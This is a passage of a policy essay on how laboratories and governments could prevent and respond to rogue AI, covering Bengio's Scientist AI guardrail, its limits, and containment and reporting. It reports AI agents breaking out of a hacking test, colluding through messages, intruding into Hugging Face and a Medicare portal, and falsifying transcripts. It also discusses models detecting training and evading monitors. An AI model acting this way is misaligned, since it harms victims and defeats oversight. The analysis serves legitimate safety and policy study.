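Suppose, for illustration, that five laboratories each have a 10% chance of producing a rogue AI. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. If the laboratories' failures are independent, the chance that at least one produces a rogue AI is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chance that all five do is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

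Now suppose the laboratories have shared their methods, and there is a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that makes all five fail together. Each laboratory's total risk stays at 10% if its chance *q* of failing without the shared flaw satisfies 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so *q* is about 5.3%. The chance of at least one failure is now 1 − 0.95 × (1 − q)⁵, or about 27.5%. The chance that all five fail is 0.05 + 0.95q⁵, which is almost exactly 5%.

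| | At least one rogue AI | No safe laboratory left |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 10% | 10% |
| Five laboratories, independent failures | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five laboratories, 5% chance of a shared flaw | 27.5% | 5% |

Both groups of five laboratories average half a failure, but the shared flaw makes failures more likely to happen together. With the flaw, at least one failure is less likely, but failure of all five is about 5,000 times as likely. If at least one laboratory fails, the chance that none is left to respond is about 1 in 41,000 when failures are independent and about 18% with the shared flaw.

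Sharing methods keeps the defenders equally capable, as Bengio intends, but it can also make them fail together. He also wants the laboratories to pursue independent lines of research, which conflicts with sharing methods. If all five laboratories start from the same base model, train it on the same data and rely on the same safety test, a fault that the test misses will be in all five systems. They could instead share their tests and warnings but control their systems in different ways, though they would lose some of the speed of working together. The chance of a shared flaw is very hard to estimate, because a flaw that everyone has overlooked does not show up in anyone's results.

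The table also shows that five laboratories, even when their failures are independent, are about four times as likely as one to produce a rogue AI. Let *f* be the chance that a rogue AI causes a catastrophe even though at least one laboratory still has a safe system, and assume that a rogue AI from a lone laboratory always causes one. Five independent laboratories are then safer than one if 0.41*f* < 0.10, so *f* has to be below about 24%. With the shared flaw, the condition is 0.05 + 0.225*f* < 0.10, so *f* has to be below about 22%. The defenders would therefore have to succeed more than three times in four for the network to be safer than a single laboratory, and they might not do so in a pandemic of the kind that Bengio and colleagues describe.

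This calculation leaves out rogue AIs from outside the network, which are the main reason to build the network. The more likely those AIs are, the more useful the extra defenders become. But the calculation shows that adding laboratories does not necessarily improve safety, and that whether it does depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence.

If the laboratories had all built their defensive AIs from one model, and that model had a hidden goal, the defenders might even join the rogue they were supposed to fight. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that AIs might collude if working together at people's expense made their goals easier to reach. They thought this especially likely among copies of the same system, or between a system and its improved versions, because these would probably have the same goals. AIs might also cooperate more easily than people do, because they can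 communicate quickly and perhaps inspect each other's workings.

### Removing the goals

Keeping defensive AIs under control was still an unsolved problem in October 2026. That month, Bengio, Hinton and more than 400 colleagues called for models capable of hacking to stay off the internet by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). An AI that watches live networks for intruders has to understand hacking and be online, so it would need an exception under their proposal.

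Bengio's answer is Scientist AI, a design he and his co-authors set out in the 2025 paper. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. Removing any one of these should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals, and can do little except answer questions with probabilities. For example, a program can be very good at estimating the chance of rain without preferring rain to sunshine.

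Today's models learn by imitating human writing, and then from rewards for answers that people like. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) attributes unintended goals to this training. A model that imitates people may pick up their wish to survive, and one rewarded for pleasing them may go from flattery to deception. LawZero's Scientist AI is meant to explain what people write without copying their motives.

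The first step is to relabel the training data so that only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter it as facts. Suppose a web page states that a chemical is harmless. An ordinary model learns to produce sentences like that one. Scientist AI would instead receive the statement that a particular author claimed this on a particular date, and it would have to work out why. The chemical may be harmless, or the author may be mistaken or work for the manufacturer. The system would therefore learn to estimate whether something is true separately from whether people say it.

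Next, the system's world model proposes theories about what causes what and weights them by how well they fit the data and how simple they are. A second part combines the theories to answer questions, using the same Bayesian averaging that Bengio applied to democracies. The preference for simplicity is also a safety feature, because every extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability. A theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions therefore starts out 1,024 times less likely. An elaborate secret plan would need far more than ten extra bits, and working on it would use computing power that the system needs for accurate predictions.

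Users can then ask a question, such as whether a given action would cause a death, and the system returns a probability. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so it can't easily pursue a plan over time. Users can also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, to remove any influence the answer might have on the outcome.

The most important restriction is that developers never reward Scientist AI during training for what happens after people act on its answers. If they did, it might learn to make the world easier to predict, just as a forecaster who earned a bonus for each correctly predicted fire would have a reason to start fires. Scientist AI learns only from a fixed set of data, and nothing it causes can change its score. Its developers call this consequence invariance.

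### How the guardrail would decide

Developers can use Scientist AI as a guardrail by putting it between an ordinary AI agent and the world. The agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause specified kinds of harm, and separate software blocks the action if the probability is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch.

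Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the rule more exact. They compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing, and measure both in log-odds. For a probability *p*, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail blocks an action if:

log-odds(harm if the agent acts) − log-odds(harm if it does not) > α

People choose the threshold α. Suppose a hospital sets it at 0.5. On a quiet day, the chance of serious harm to the hospital's systems is 1% without the patch and 2% with it, because patches sometimes break things. The difference in log-odds is about 0.7, which is above the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the patch. During a cyberattack, the chance might be 30% without the patch and 10% with it. The difference is then about −1.35, so the guardrail allows the patch, even though the risk of harm with it is five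 times as high as on the quiet day. These numbers are invented, but they show why the comparison with doing nothing matters for defence. If the guardrail measured only the risk of acting, any limit that blocked the patch on the quiet day would also block it during the attack.

People also have to define harm, and words like "damage" are open to interpretation. For example, it may be unclear whether shutting down a server for ten minutes counts. The 2025 paper's cautious approach is to block an action if any plausible reading of the safety rules makes the risk too high. That closes loopholes but also blocks more actions that would have been fine.

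### A proof with conditions

The 2026 paper also contains a theorem about how likely training is to produce a dangerous version of the predictor. By dangerous, it means one that would cause a serious harm more often than a set threshold allows, even behind the guardrail. In simplified notation:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

All possible predictors can be grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal Bayesian ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million.

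Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because a predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way to help bring about a complicated catastrophe. Unintended errors hardly ever form such a pattern. They argue that *C* is modest because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers, so it would favour dangerous answers only by coincidence.

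The inequality is not very controversial, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether *C* is small. A sceptic could point out that useful neural networks are extremely rare among random ones, and training finds them anyway. The system also has to model schemers and liars to predict people well, and some of that machinery might influence its own answers. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scheming system of this kind would have to either reveal its scheming in its explanations or keep making coordinated errors, which training penalises. This argument is reasonable, but it does not measure *C*. The paper also sets out requirements for relabelling the data without supplying a finished method, so the proof is best read as a list of what engineers would have to achieve.

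The theorem covers only a single predictor, and the question of how several would interact is left to later work. It also excludes adversarial queries, which are inputs designed to fool the system. Both limits matter a great deal to a coalition, because a network of laboratories would run several predictors and a rogue AI would presumably try to fool them.

The theorem does not cover people misusing accurate answers, or honest mistakes caused by too little data. It mainly concerns harms that require many wrong answers or very large errors, so it might not cover a moderate error that leads to the approval of one disastrous action. Bengio and colleagues also say they have not completely solved eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report everything it knows. Their system has to put its reasoning into sentences and give each one a probability, but it could still hold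 beliefs it cannot put into words.

### Can one AI reliably check another?

Several critics object to the idea of a guardrail, even an honest one. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a dilemma for Bengio's plan. It presents theorems showing that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt sent to a more powerful AI. Bengio accepts that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. But if developers had a trustworthy AI that was just as capable, and probably cost about as much to run, it is unclear why they would use the untrustworthy one at all.

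In the long run, Bengio could agree, because the 2026 design allows developers to build a system that acts by surrounding the predictor with ordinary software that people can audit, so they might not need an untrustworthy agent. The dilemma is more serious in the short run. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail to attach to existing commercial models, and that it had about 40 employees in July. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that he would first demonstrate the method on open-source models and then look for someone to fund training at frontier scale. Until that happens, the guardrail will probably be weaker than the best agents it is meant to check, which is the situation the theorems describe. Part of LawZero's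 recent public funding will go towards its own computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, and that may narrow the gap.

The same critics ask why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need another to check the experiments it proposes. This objection is weaker, because a system can be completely honest about which experiment would teach scientists the most and still propose a dangerous one. For example, an honest answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious is dangerous because it is accurate.

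*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a more general result, which applies to every guardrail on a language model that can produce any finite text. A guard can block everything forbidden and allow everything permitted only if some algorithm can always decide whether a text breaks the rules. For some rules no such algorithm exists, so a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless texts. The result does not show how often a guardrail would make mistakes in practice, and Bengio promises only low probabilities of harm. But it does mean that a coalition would have to decide whether it preferred a guardrail that sometimes blocks harmless actions or one that sometimes allows forbidden ones. In defence, blocking a harmless action can also be deadly if the action was an urgent repair.

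Some predictions also change what they predict. If a trusted AI announced that a bank would probably collapse, customers might withdraw their money and make it collapse. If it announced that the bank was safe, they might leave their money there. Either forecast would prove accurate, so the choice between them cannot be based on accuracy. Bengio and colleagues would have the software around the predictor choose, using criteria that people had written down and could audit. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests that when the estimate of harm is a range, the guardrail should judge an action by the upper end and be able to allow the action, block it or defer the decision. This is sensible, though deferring would not help much in an attack that lasted minutes.

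A rogue AI that invents something new may be the most difficult case. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where nobody can be sure of having found every peak without visiting every point. If Scientist AI's theories don't include a particular way to cause harm, it may rate a dangerous action as safe. They suggest giving it every theory that human scientists have proposed so that it at least covers what people already know, but an attacker smarter than people would look for methods those theories don't cover.

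### What anyone has tested so far

Evidence from working systems is thin. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described Scientist AI as under development. The one experiment on LawZero's *Research* page addresses a different question, whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The researchers disturbed the activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed a particular sentence, either blanking out part of it or adding random noise. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn to tell the two kinds of disturbance apart.

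Developers sometimes use that kind of blanking during training and that kind of noise afterwards, so a model might be able to work out whether it is in training. This matters for any defensive AI that people test before they trust it, because a system with hidden goals could behave well whenever it detected training and differently later. A system without goals would have no reason to act differently. Bengio claims this advantage for his design, but the experiment does not test whether anyone can build such a system.

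SafePred, another guardrail that works by prediction, shows how an agent can misinterpret a forecast. In one case in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), SafePred gave a risk score of zero to an agent's planned action in an appeal to restore a video. The agent took this to mean that it had met all the procedural requirements, which the score did not show, and went ahead with its plan. Scientist AI is supposed to block actions, and an agent cannot reason its way around a block so easily. But it would still allow any action it wrongly considered safe, and its approval might lead people or agents to check less carefully.

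These problems are a reason to use Scientist AI with other protections. *AI Safety* recommends adding varied and partly independent controls. This applies the lesson of the five laboratories to a single system. A second guardrail trained on the same data by the same method might miss the same attacks, but a rule that limits which computers an agent can reach would not depend on predicting the attack correctly.

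### The rogue without a guardrail

A guardrail works only on a system it is attached to. A laboratory can put one on its own agents, and a law might require companies to do the same. But a terrorist group would leave it off, and an AI that copied itself to other computers might leave it behind. So even a perfect Scientist AI would mainly help prevent rogue AIs and keep the defenders under control. Building one would not by itself mean that defenders of equal ability can beat a rogue AI that is already loose.

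To fight a rogue AI, a coalition would probably need its own agents that could act quickly, with Scientist AI checking their actions. These checks would slow the agents down, giving an equally intelligent rogue without such checks an advantage. The coalition could compensate by giving its agents more computing power or approving certain responses in advance, but it could not eliminate the disadvantage caused by the checks without giving up control of its agents.

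The laboratories could test some of this before an emergency. Several of them could each build a guardrail using a different method, then have the same team attack them all. If most successful attacks got past only one guardrail, the case for several defenders would be much stronger. If the same attacks got past every guardrail, the coalition would have paid for five laboratories but gained little more protection than one would provide.

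## What could a coalition do once an AI is out of control?

Once an AI is out of control, people have to notice it, warn others, work out whose it is, cut it off from the machines it is using, fix the flaws it exploited, shut down every copy and repair the damage. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that researchers have written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do afterwards. Companies own most of the machines and records involved, so governments can take few of these steps without the companies' help. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how well companies and governments managed the early steps.

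### Two break-ins

On 11 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to be working alone on a hacking test, but they had begun leaving each other messages and had reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to controlling several of the company's computing clusters.

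Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Their investigation for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

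The other incident happened in Australia on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

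In both cases, OpenAI was running the agents and could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The incidents therefore show more about how quickly people notice and report an attack than about whether they could remove an AI that had copied itself elsewhere.

### Who notices first?

A developer has the best chance of noticing the problem early because it can monitor its agents' actions and often their written reasoning. But it has to be looking, and the right people have to understand what they see. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The managers who dealt with a related outage on 5 July did not know how significant this was. On 19 July, eight days after the agents had entered Hugging Face, an alert about OpenAI's own systems prompted the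 company to begin the investigation that uncovered the attack.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. At the time, the company already had software that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI has had time to improve its monitoring since July, so the version it had then might have done worse. Still, better monitoring at OpenAI would probably have helped more in this case than anything a foreign government could have done.

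Victims did not always detect the attacks. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. Australia's government did not notice the Medicare breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of past agent runs.

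Governments could help by agreeing on which warning signs to look for. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, finds no consensus on the best warning signs of lost control. It recommends a shared definition, common criteria for detection and better tracking of computing resources. A coalition could also circulate the traces of an attack on one member so that others could search their own records for them. But if a criminal group runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, no developer may be monitoring it, in which case the first warning would have to come from a victim.

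### How much time would a reporting duty have saved?

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes requiring companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency can coordinate an emergency response. The Medicare records allow an estimate of what this requirement would have changed.

| What people were waiting for | Delay | Effect of a 24-hour duty |
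|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to record the breach internally, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | None |
| OpenAI to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days | Cut to one day |
| The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials to hear about it | 9 days | None, unless the report went to the right office |

The government would have received the report by about 13 August, 55 days after the breach instead of 83. Australia caused most of the nine-day delay after the actual report. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later during a daily check. They then took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. A list of national contacts, with someone on duty at all hours, would cost very little and could have removed much of this delay.

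A national duty to report might not have helped Australia, because an American company could have met it by telling an American agency. A coalition could require that agency to pass the report on immediately to any member whose systems the AI had entered. It could also ask companies to notify the affected country directly, so that a delay at the agency would not hold up the warning.

A reporting duty would not have kept the files private, since the agent broke in and read them in the early hours of one morning, and it would not have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner. A company could reduce its legal exposure by looking less carefully for breaches, unless the law also required it to monitor its agents. The date of discovery could also be disputed. If the deadline started only after a company had confirmed every detail, OpenAI might have argued that it needed most of those 29 days. Starting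 it at the first reasonable suspicion would bring reports sooner but produce more false alarms.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim soon after finding the connection, so a duty to report completed attacks would have made little difference. A duty to report the May warnings could have made more of a difference. The 2025 proposal would require companies to explain why a frontier model does not threaten national security, then report any event that weakens that explanation. Agents reaching the internet from a supposedly closed environment would seem to qualify. But the proposal requires the explanation before a company deploys a model, and the main model in the attack was for internal research only. A reporting law would have to cover models that companies never intend to release.

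The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, says rules of this kind already exist in California, New York and the European Union. It points out that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for when an AI crosses a dangerous threshold.

### Whose AI is it?

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent ran on. It had also told law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

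OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence. On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also seen the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The companies made the connection the same day they compared these details, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

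A coalition could make such comparisons routine. A national cyber agency could collect traces from victims and ask every major developer to check them against its records, while cloud companies identified the customers behind suspicious accounts. Governments would have to protect firms that shared evidence in good faith and keep trade secrets out of what was shared. This would work less well against an open-weight model, because identifying the model does not identify the person who ran it.

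The evidence may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues checked transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate the root causes of serious incidents, including whether agents deceived people and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests first releasing basic facts from a narrower inquiry. Coalition members could agree in advance to give a standing team access to company records, so that the team would not have to negotiate this during an emergency.

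Blaming the wrong party for an attack can be more dangerous than taking longer to identify the attacker. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes exercises in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive were responsible. Knowing who was responsible proved key to deciding how to respond to other countries. If officials had blamed a rival government in that first week, they might have retaliated against a country that was also under attack.

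### Cutting it off

The company running an AI can act fastest. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff closed 311 parts of the software system the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. It then found another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. Even with control of its own computers, OpenAI needed ten days from the first alert to find and stop that last version.

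A government deadline measured in days would be too long for the first part of this work. The agents took less than 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's systems, so a company could meet a 24-hour reporting deadline and the response could still start after the damage was done. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A coalition could ask all frontier developers to adopt a similar rule, and could test whether they are able to follow it overnight on a weekend.

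Agents can also use machines that their developer does not control. During the July attack, they used a customer's computing space at Modal, a cloud company, and someone's account at an unnamed storage service. The customer or the cloud provider can close such an account, and a national authority may be able to order its closure. If the provider is abroad, its government may have to act, so coalition members could agree to carry out each other's emergency requests while a court or regulator reviewed them. These requests would need clear limits, because disconnecting the wrong account could stop a hospital or a payment system. According to Somani and colleagues, developers' safety plans lack clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

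Closing one account leaves open the flaw that an AI used to get in. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which made some of the exploited software, and worked with it to check the repairs. Other organisations using the same software then had to install the repairs. National cyber agencies are well suited to help with this step, because they already warn companies about dangerous flaws and work with their counterparts abroad. They can warn power companies and hospitals before publishing details that attackers could use, but they usually cannot install the repairs for them.

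### If it has already spread around the world

Shutting accounts one by one may not be enough if an AI has copied itself to many countries. Another RAND study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), considers an extreme case in which such an AI threatens large numbers of people and the survival of the US government. It examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the internet, and AI programs that fight the rogue one. It leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre.

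A nuclear explosion high above the ground can produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics. At its strongest, the pulse reaches 50,000 volts per metre, enough to create 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna and destroy small components connected to it. But one explosion produces at least three-quarters of that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland. To cover a tenth of the Earth's land, the United States would need:

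(150,000,000 km² × 0.10) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

Even then, many computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse inside by a factor of ten, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse could also destroy electrical grids that people need to fight back and stay alive. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks this option may not be viable, and considers it only as a last resort.

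Shutting down the internet would at least avoid nuclear explosions, but there is no single switch for it. One approach is for the largest network operators to stop announcing the routes that traffic uses to reach them. This could make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but most of those operators are probably outside the United States. Another is to disable the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups might still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

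Governments could also disconnect internet exchanges, the physical sites where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 of these, along with over 600 undersea cables that are in use or planned. Vermeer estimates that disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. Cutting everything off would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and some traffic would still get through on private links and satellites. Any successful shutdown would do immense harm to businesses and public services. It would also only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and remove the surviving copies without the internet.

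Vermeer's third option would use one of two kinds of AI program. "Digital vermin" would spread between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue needs, while "hunter/killer AI" would try to find and erase it. He considers AI tools more promising than the other options but still highly speculative. A hunter might need so much freedom to win that people could no longer control it, which is a general problem with defensive AIs. But it might have more computing power than the rogue, because governments could give it whole data centres while the rogue might have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

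Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to work reliably, which strengthens the case for preventing the emergency and for working with other countries before it starts. Governments that had already made plans with their partners could respond quickly at local and national level instead of trying to disrupt the whole world from Washington. They could decide in advance which data centres to isolate first, who could give the order, which hospital connections to keep open and how officials would communicate if the internet failed.

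But he does not test whether a coordinated response would defeat a rogue AI. His study gives good reasons to doubt that one country could do it alone, but those reasons are weaker evidence that several could do it together. Joint exercises would be a relatively cheap way to find out where the plans fail. They should include the companies that own the machines, since government officials cannot learn much about shutting down a data centre without them.

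### Getting back to normal

After containing an attack, people still have to decide which systems they can trust. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its passwords and keys, while OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster. A hospital might have to do the same while treating patients. If even one copy of a self-spreading AI remained, it could reinfect the restored systems. Members of a coalition could share specialists, clean copies of essential software and spare equipment. They could also help fund repairs in poorer countries, where an AI might otherwise keep running longer.

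*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides protective measures like these into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the harm afterwards. For example, a health agency could keep an agent out of its systems, limit what it could read if it got in, and have backups ready if it damaged anything. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should make resilience central to their AI strategies because damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Backups and manual ways of working would also help after an ordinary cyberattack, so governments do not need to be certain that AI will go rogue before paying for them.

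Some of the institutions already exist. Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, to shocks caused by AI. It also suggests that the UN's office for digital technology write procedures for cross-border incidents. Neither would require a new treaty. These organisations can bring the right people together quickly, but they could not order OpenAI to stop a model or Modal to close an account.

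### What would a hotline to Beijing do?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls them "SI incidents" because President Trump prefers the term "super intelligence". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both governments' statements, which also announce a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024 had gone badly. Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical concern and moved on to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Both governments became more interested after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in 2026.

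The United States and China did not initially explain how their alert channel for superintelligence incidents would work, which agencies would use it or what counted as an incident, as VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported. They were still developing the channel in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

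In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He suggests that one trigger might be an agent breaking into computers in either country. Without domestic reporting, an American official could answer a call from Beijing within seconds but not know what an American company's agents were doing.

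The channel would be most useful for preventing a misunderstanding. If an AI from one country damaged a power grid in the other, officials could say that nobody had ordered the attack and provide evidence quickly. The other side might not believe them, but it would have something to check before retaliating. National cyber agencies are more useful for the slower technical work of tracing an intrusion and fixing flaws. Australia would have benefited from that kind of cooperation in June, whereas a line between Washington and Beijing would have helped it only if one of them had passed the message on.

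### Do the members have to be democracies?

Most of these steps depend more on competence and working contacts than on whether a government is elected. A Chinese company can spot an escaped agent, and Chinese officials can warn a hospital in another country about it. China's government also has its own reasons to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

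Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, to reconstruct about 17,600 recorded events from the July attack. It chose GLM 5.2 because the safeguards on commercial models could not distinguish the company's investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face ran the model on its own hardware, so it did not have to send stolen passwords to Z.ai or trust the Chinese government with them.

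Democracy may help people learn from a failure. Australians know that officials missed an email for a day and a half because a senator asked for the documents and a minister released them. An authoritarian government could investigate just as thoroughly in private, but outsiders would find it harder to check its conclusions. This matters most for attribution, because a government needs others to believe its evidence.

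The case for restricting membership is strongest where members would share secrets or obey each other's orders. A government that received details of an unrepaired flaw could use them to attack, and one that could request an emergency shutdown might falsely describe an opposition website as part of a rogue AI. Courts and independent regulators offer some protection, though democracies also spy on one another and their governments sometimes ignore legal limits. A coalition could therefore limit these secrets and powers to a small trusted group while accepting warnings from anyone. It might also choose members based on where the equipment is. Vermeer's examples of the busiest internet exchanges are in São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, London and Virginia.

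## Should the United States lead the coalition?

A coalition that wants to test, restrict or stop the leading AI models needs Washington's help, because American companies make most of them. Several proposals would build the coalition around the United States to keep democracies ahead of their rivals in AI, whereas Bengio wanted his laboratories' rules to forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. Such a coalition would also leave America's allies dependent on American decisions. In June 2026, for example, Washington barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models.

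### Three circles of cooperation

The most detailed security plan is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), published in December 2024 by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. It begins with two threats. The first is that hostile governments or criminals might attack with the most advanced AI, perhaps using models quite unlike any that Western companies have made. The second is that people might lose control of a highly capable, misaligned model. Together these cover roughly what Bengio meant by rogue AI in 2023, but Zelikow and colleagues write much more about enemies than about loss of control, and they take no position on how soon AGI might arrive or how dangerous it would be.

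Their main argument is that governments need to be able to evaluate dangerous models themselves. Companies had most of the money, staff and expertise for testing, but they test the products they plan to sell. An enemy might train a very different model on military or criminal data, and no company makes money by working out what that model could do. Companies also lack the secret intelligence they would need to know what to look for.

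Government scientists would therefore have to make some models dangerous on purpose. They would push existing models to do what an enemy might train them to do, and would probably also need models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". Zelikow and colleagues compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists work with deadly pathogens in high-security laboratories. The work might also reveal signs that someone else was building such a model. But it would make the hardest problem in Bengio's plan worse, because a thief who broke into one of these laboratories could find a model already trained to cause harm.

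Zelikow and colleagues think public institutions have no prospect of matching the companies' money, staff and knowledge. Companies would do most of the work in partnership with governments, which would then have an interest in keeping those companies profitable. Bengio made his laboratories non-profit to escape that kind of commercial pressure. Zelikow and colleagues also read the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, as letting an American president compel firms to take part if persuasion failed, and to give the government priority on their chips.

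The coalition would have three circles. The smallest would share secrets and do the dangerous research. It would start with the American and British AI safety institutes, which were already testing models together, and other allies might join after negotiation. Bengio had suggested the Five Eyes, but Zelikow and colleagues would not admit its other members automatically, because that alliance grew out of intercepting communications and serves a different purpose.

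A wider circle would include other safety institutes and the countries that supply AI hardware. Outside China, that hardware comes mainly from the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. China could join if it set up its own safety institute. The widest circle would offer every country scientific advice and some of AI's benefits.

This is more open than an alliance against China. Zelikow and colleagues start small because they think universal agreements have a poor record of controlling dangerous technology. Even the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement, the 1963 test ban, although both governments controlled their own bombs.

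### Chips for members

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The entente would secure a lead in powerful AI by controlling the supply of chips, then use military strength and an offer of shared benefits to win over other countries.

By June 2026, Amodei had added common safety rules to this plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would trade chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and work together to deny both to adversaries. They would share economic benefits, for example by coordinating their approval of new medicines. They would also defend one another with AI-run cyberdefences, drones and intelligence-gathering, and promise not to use AI to repress their own people.

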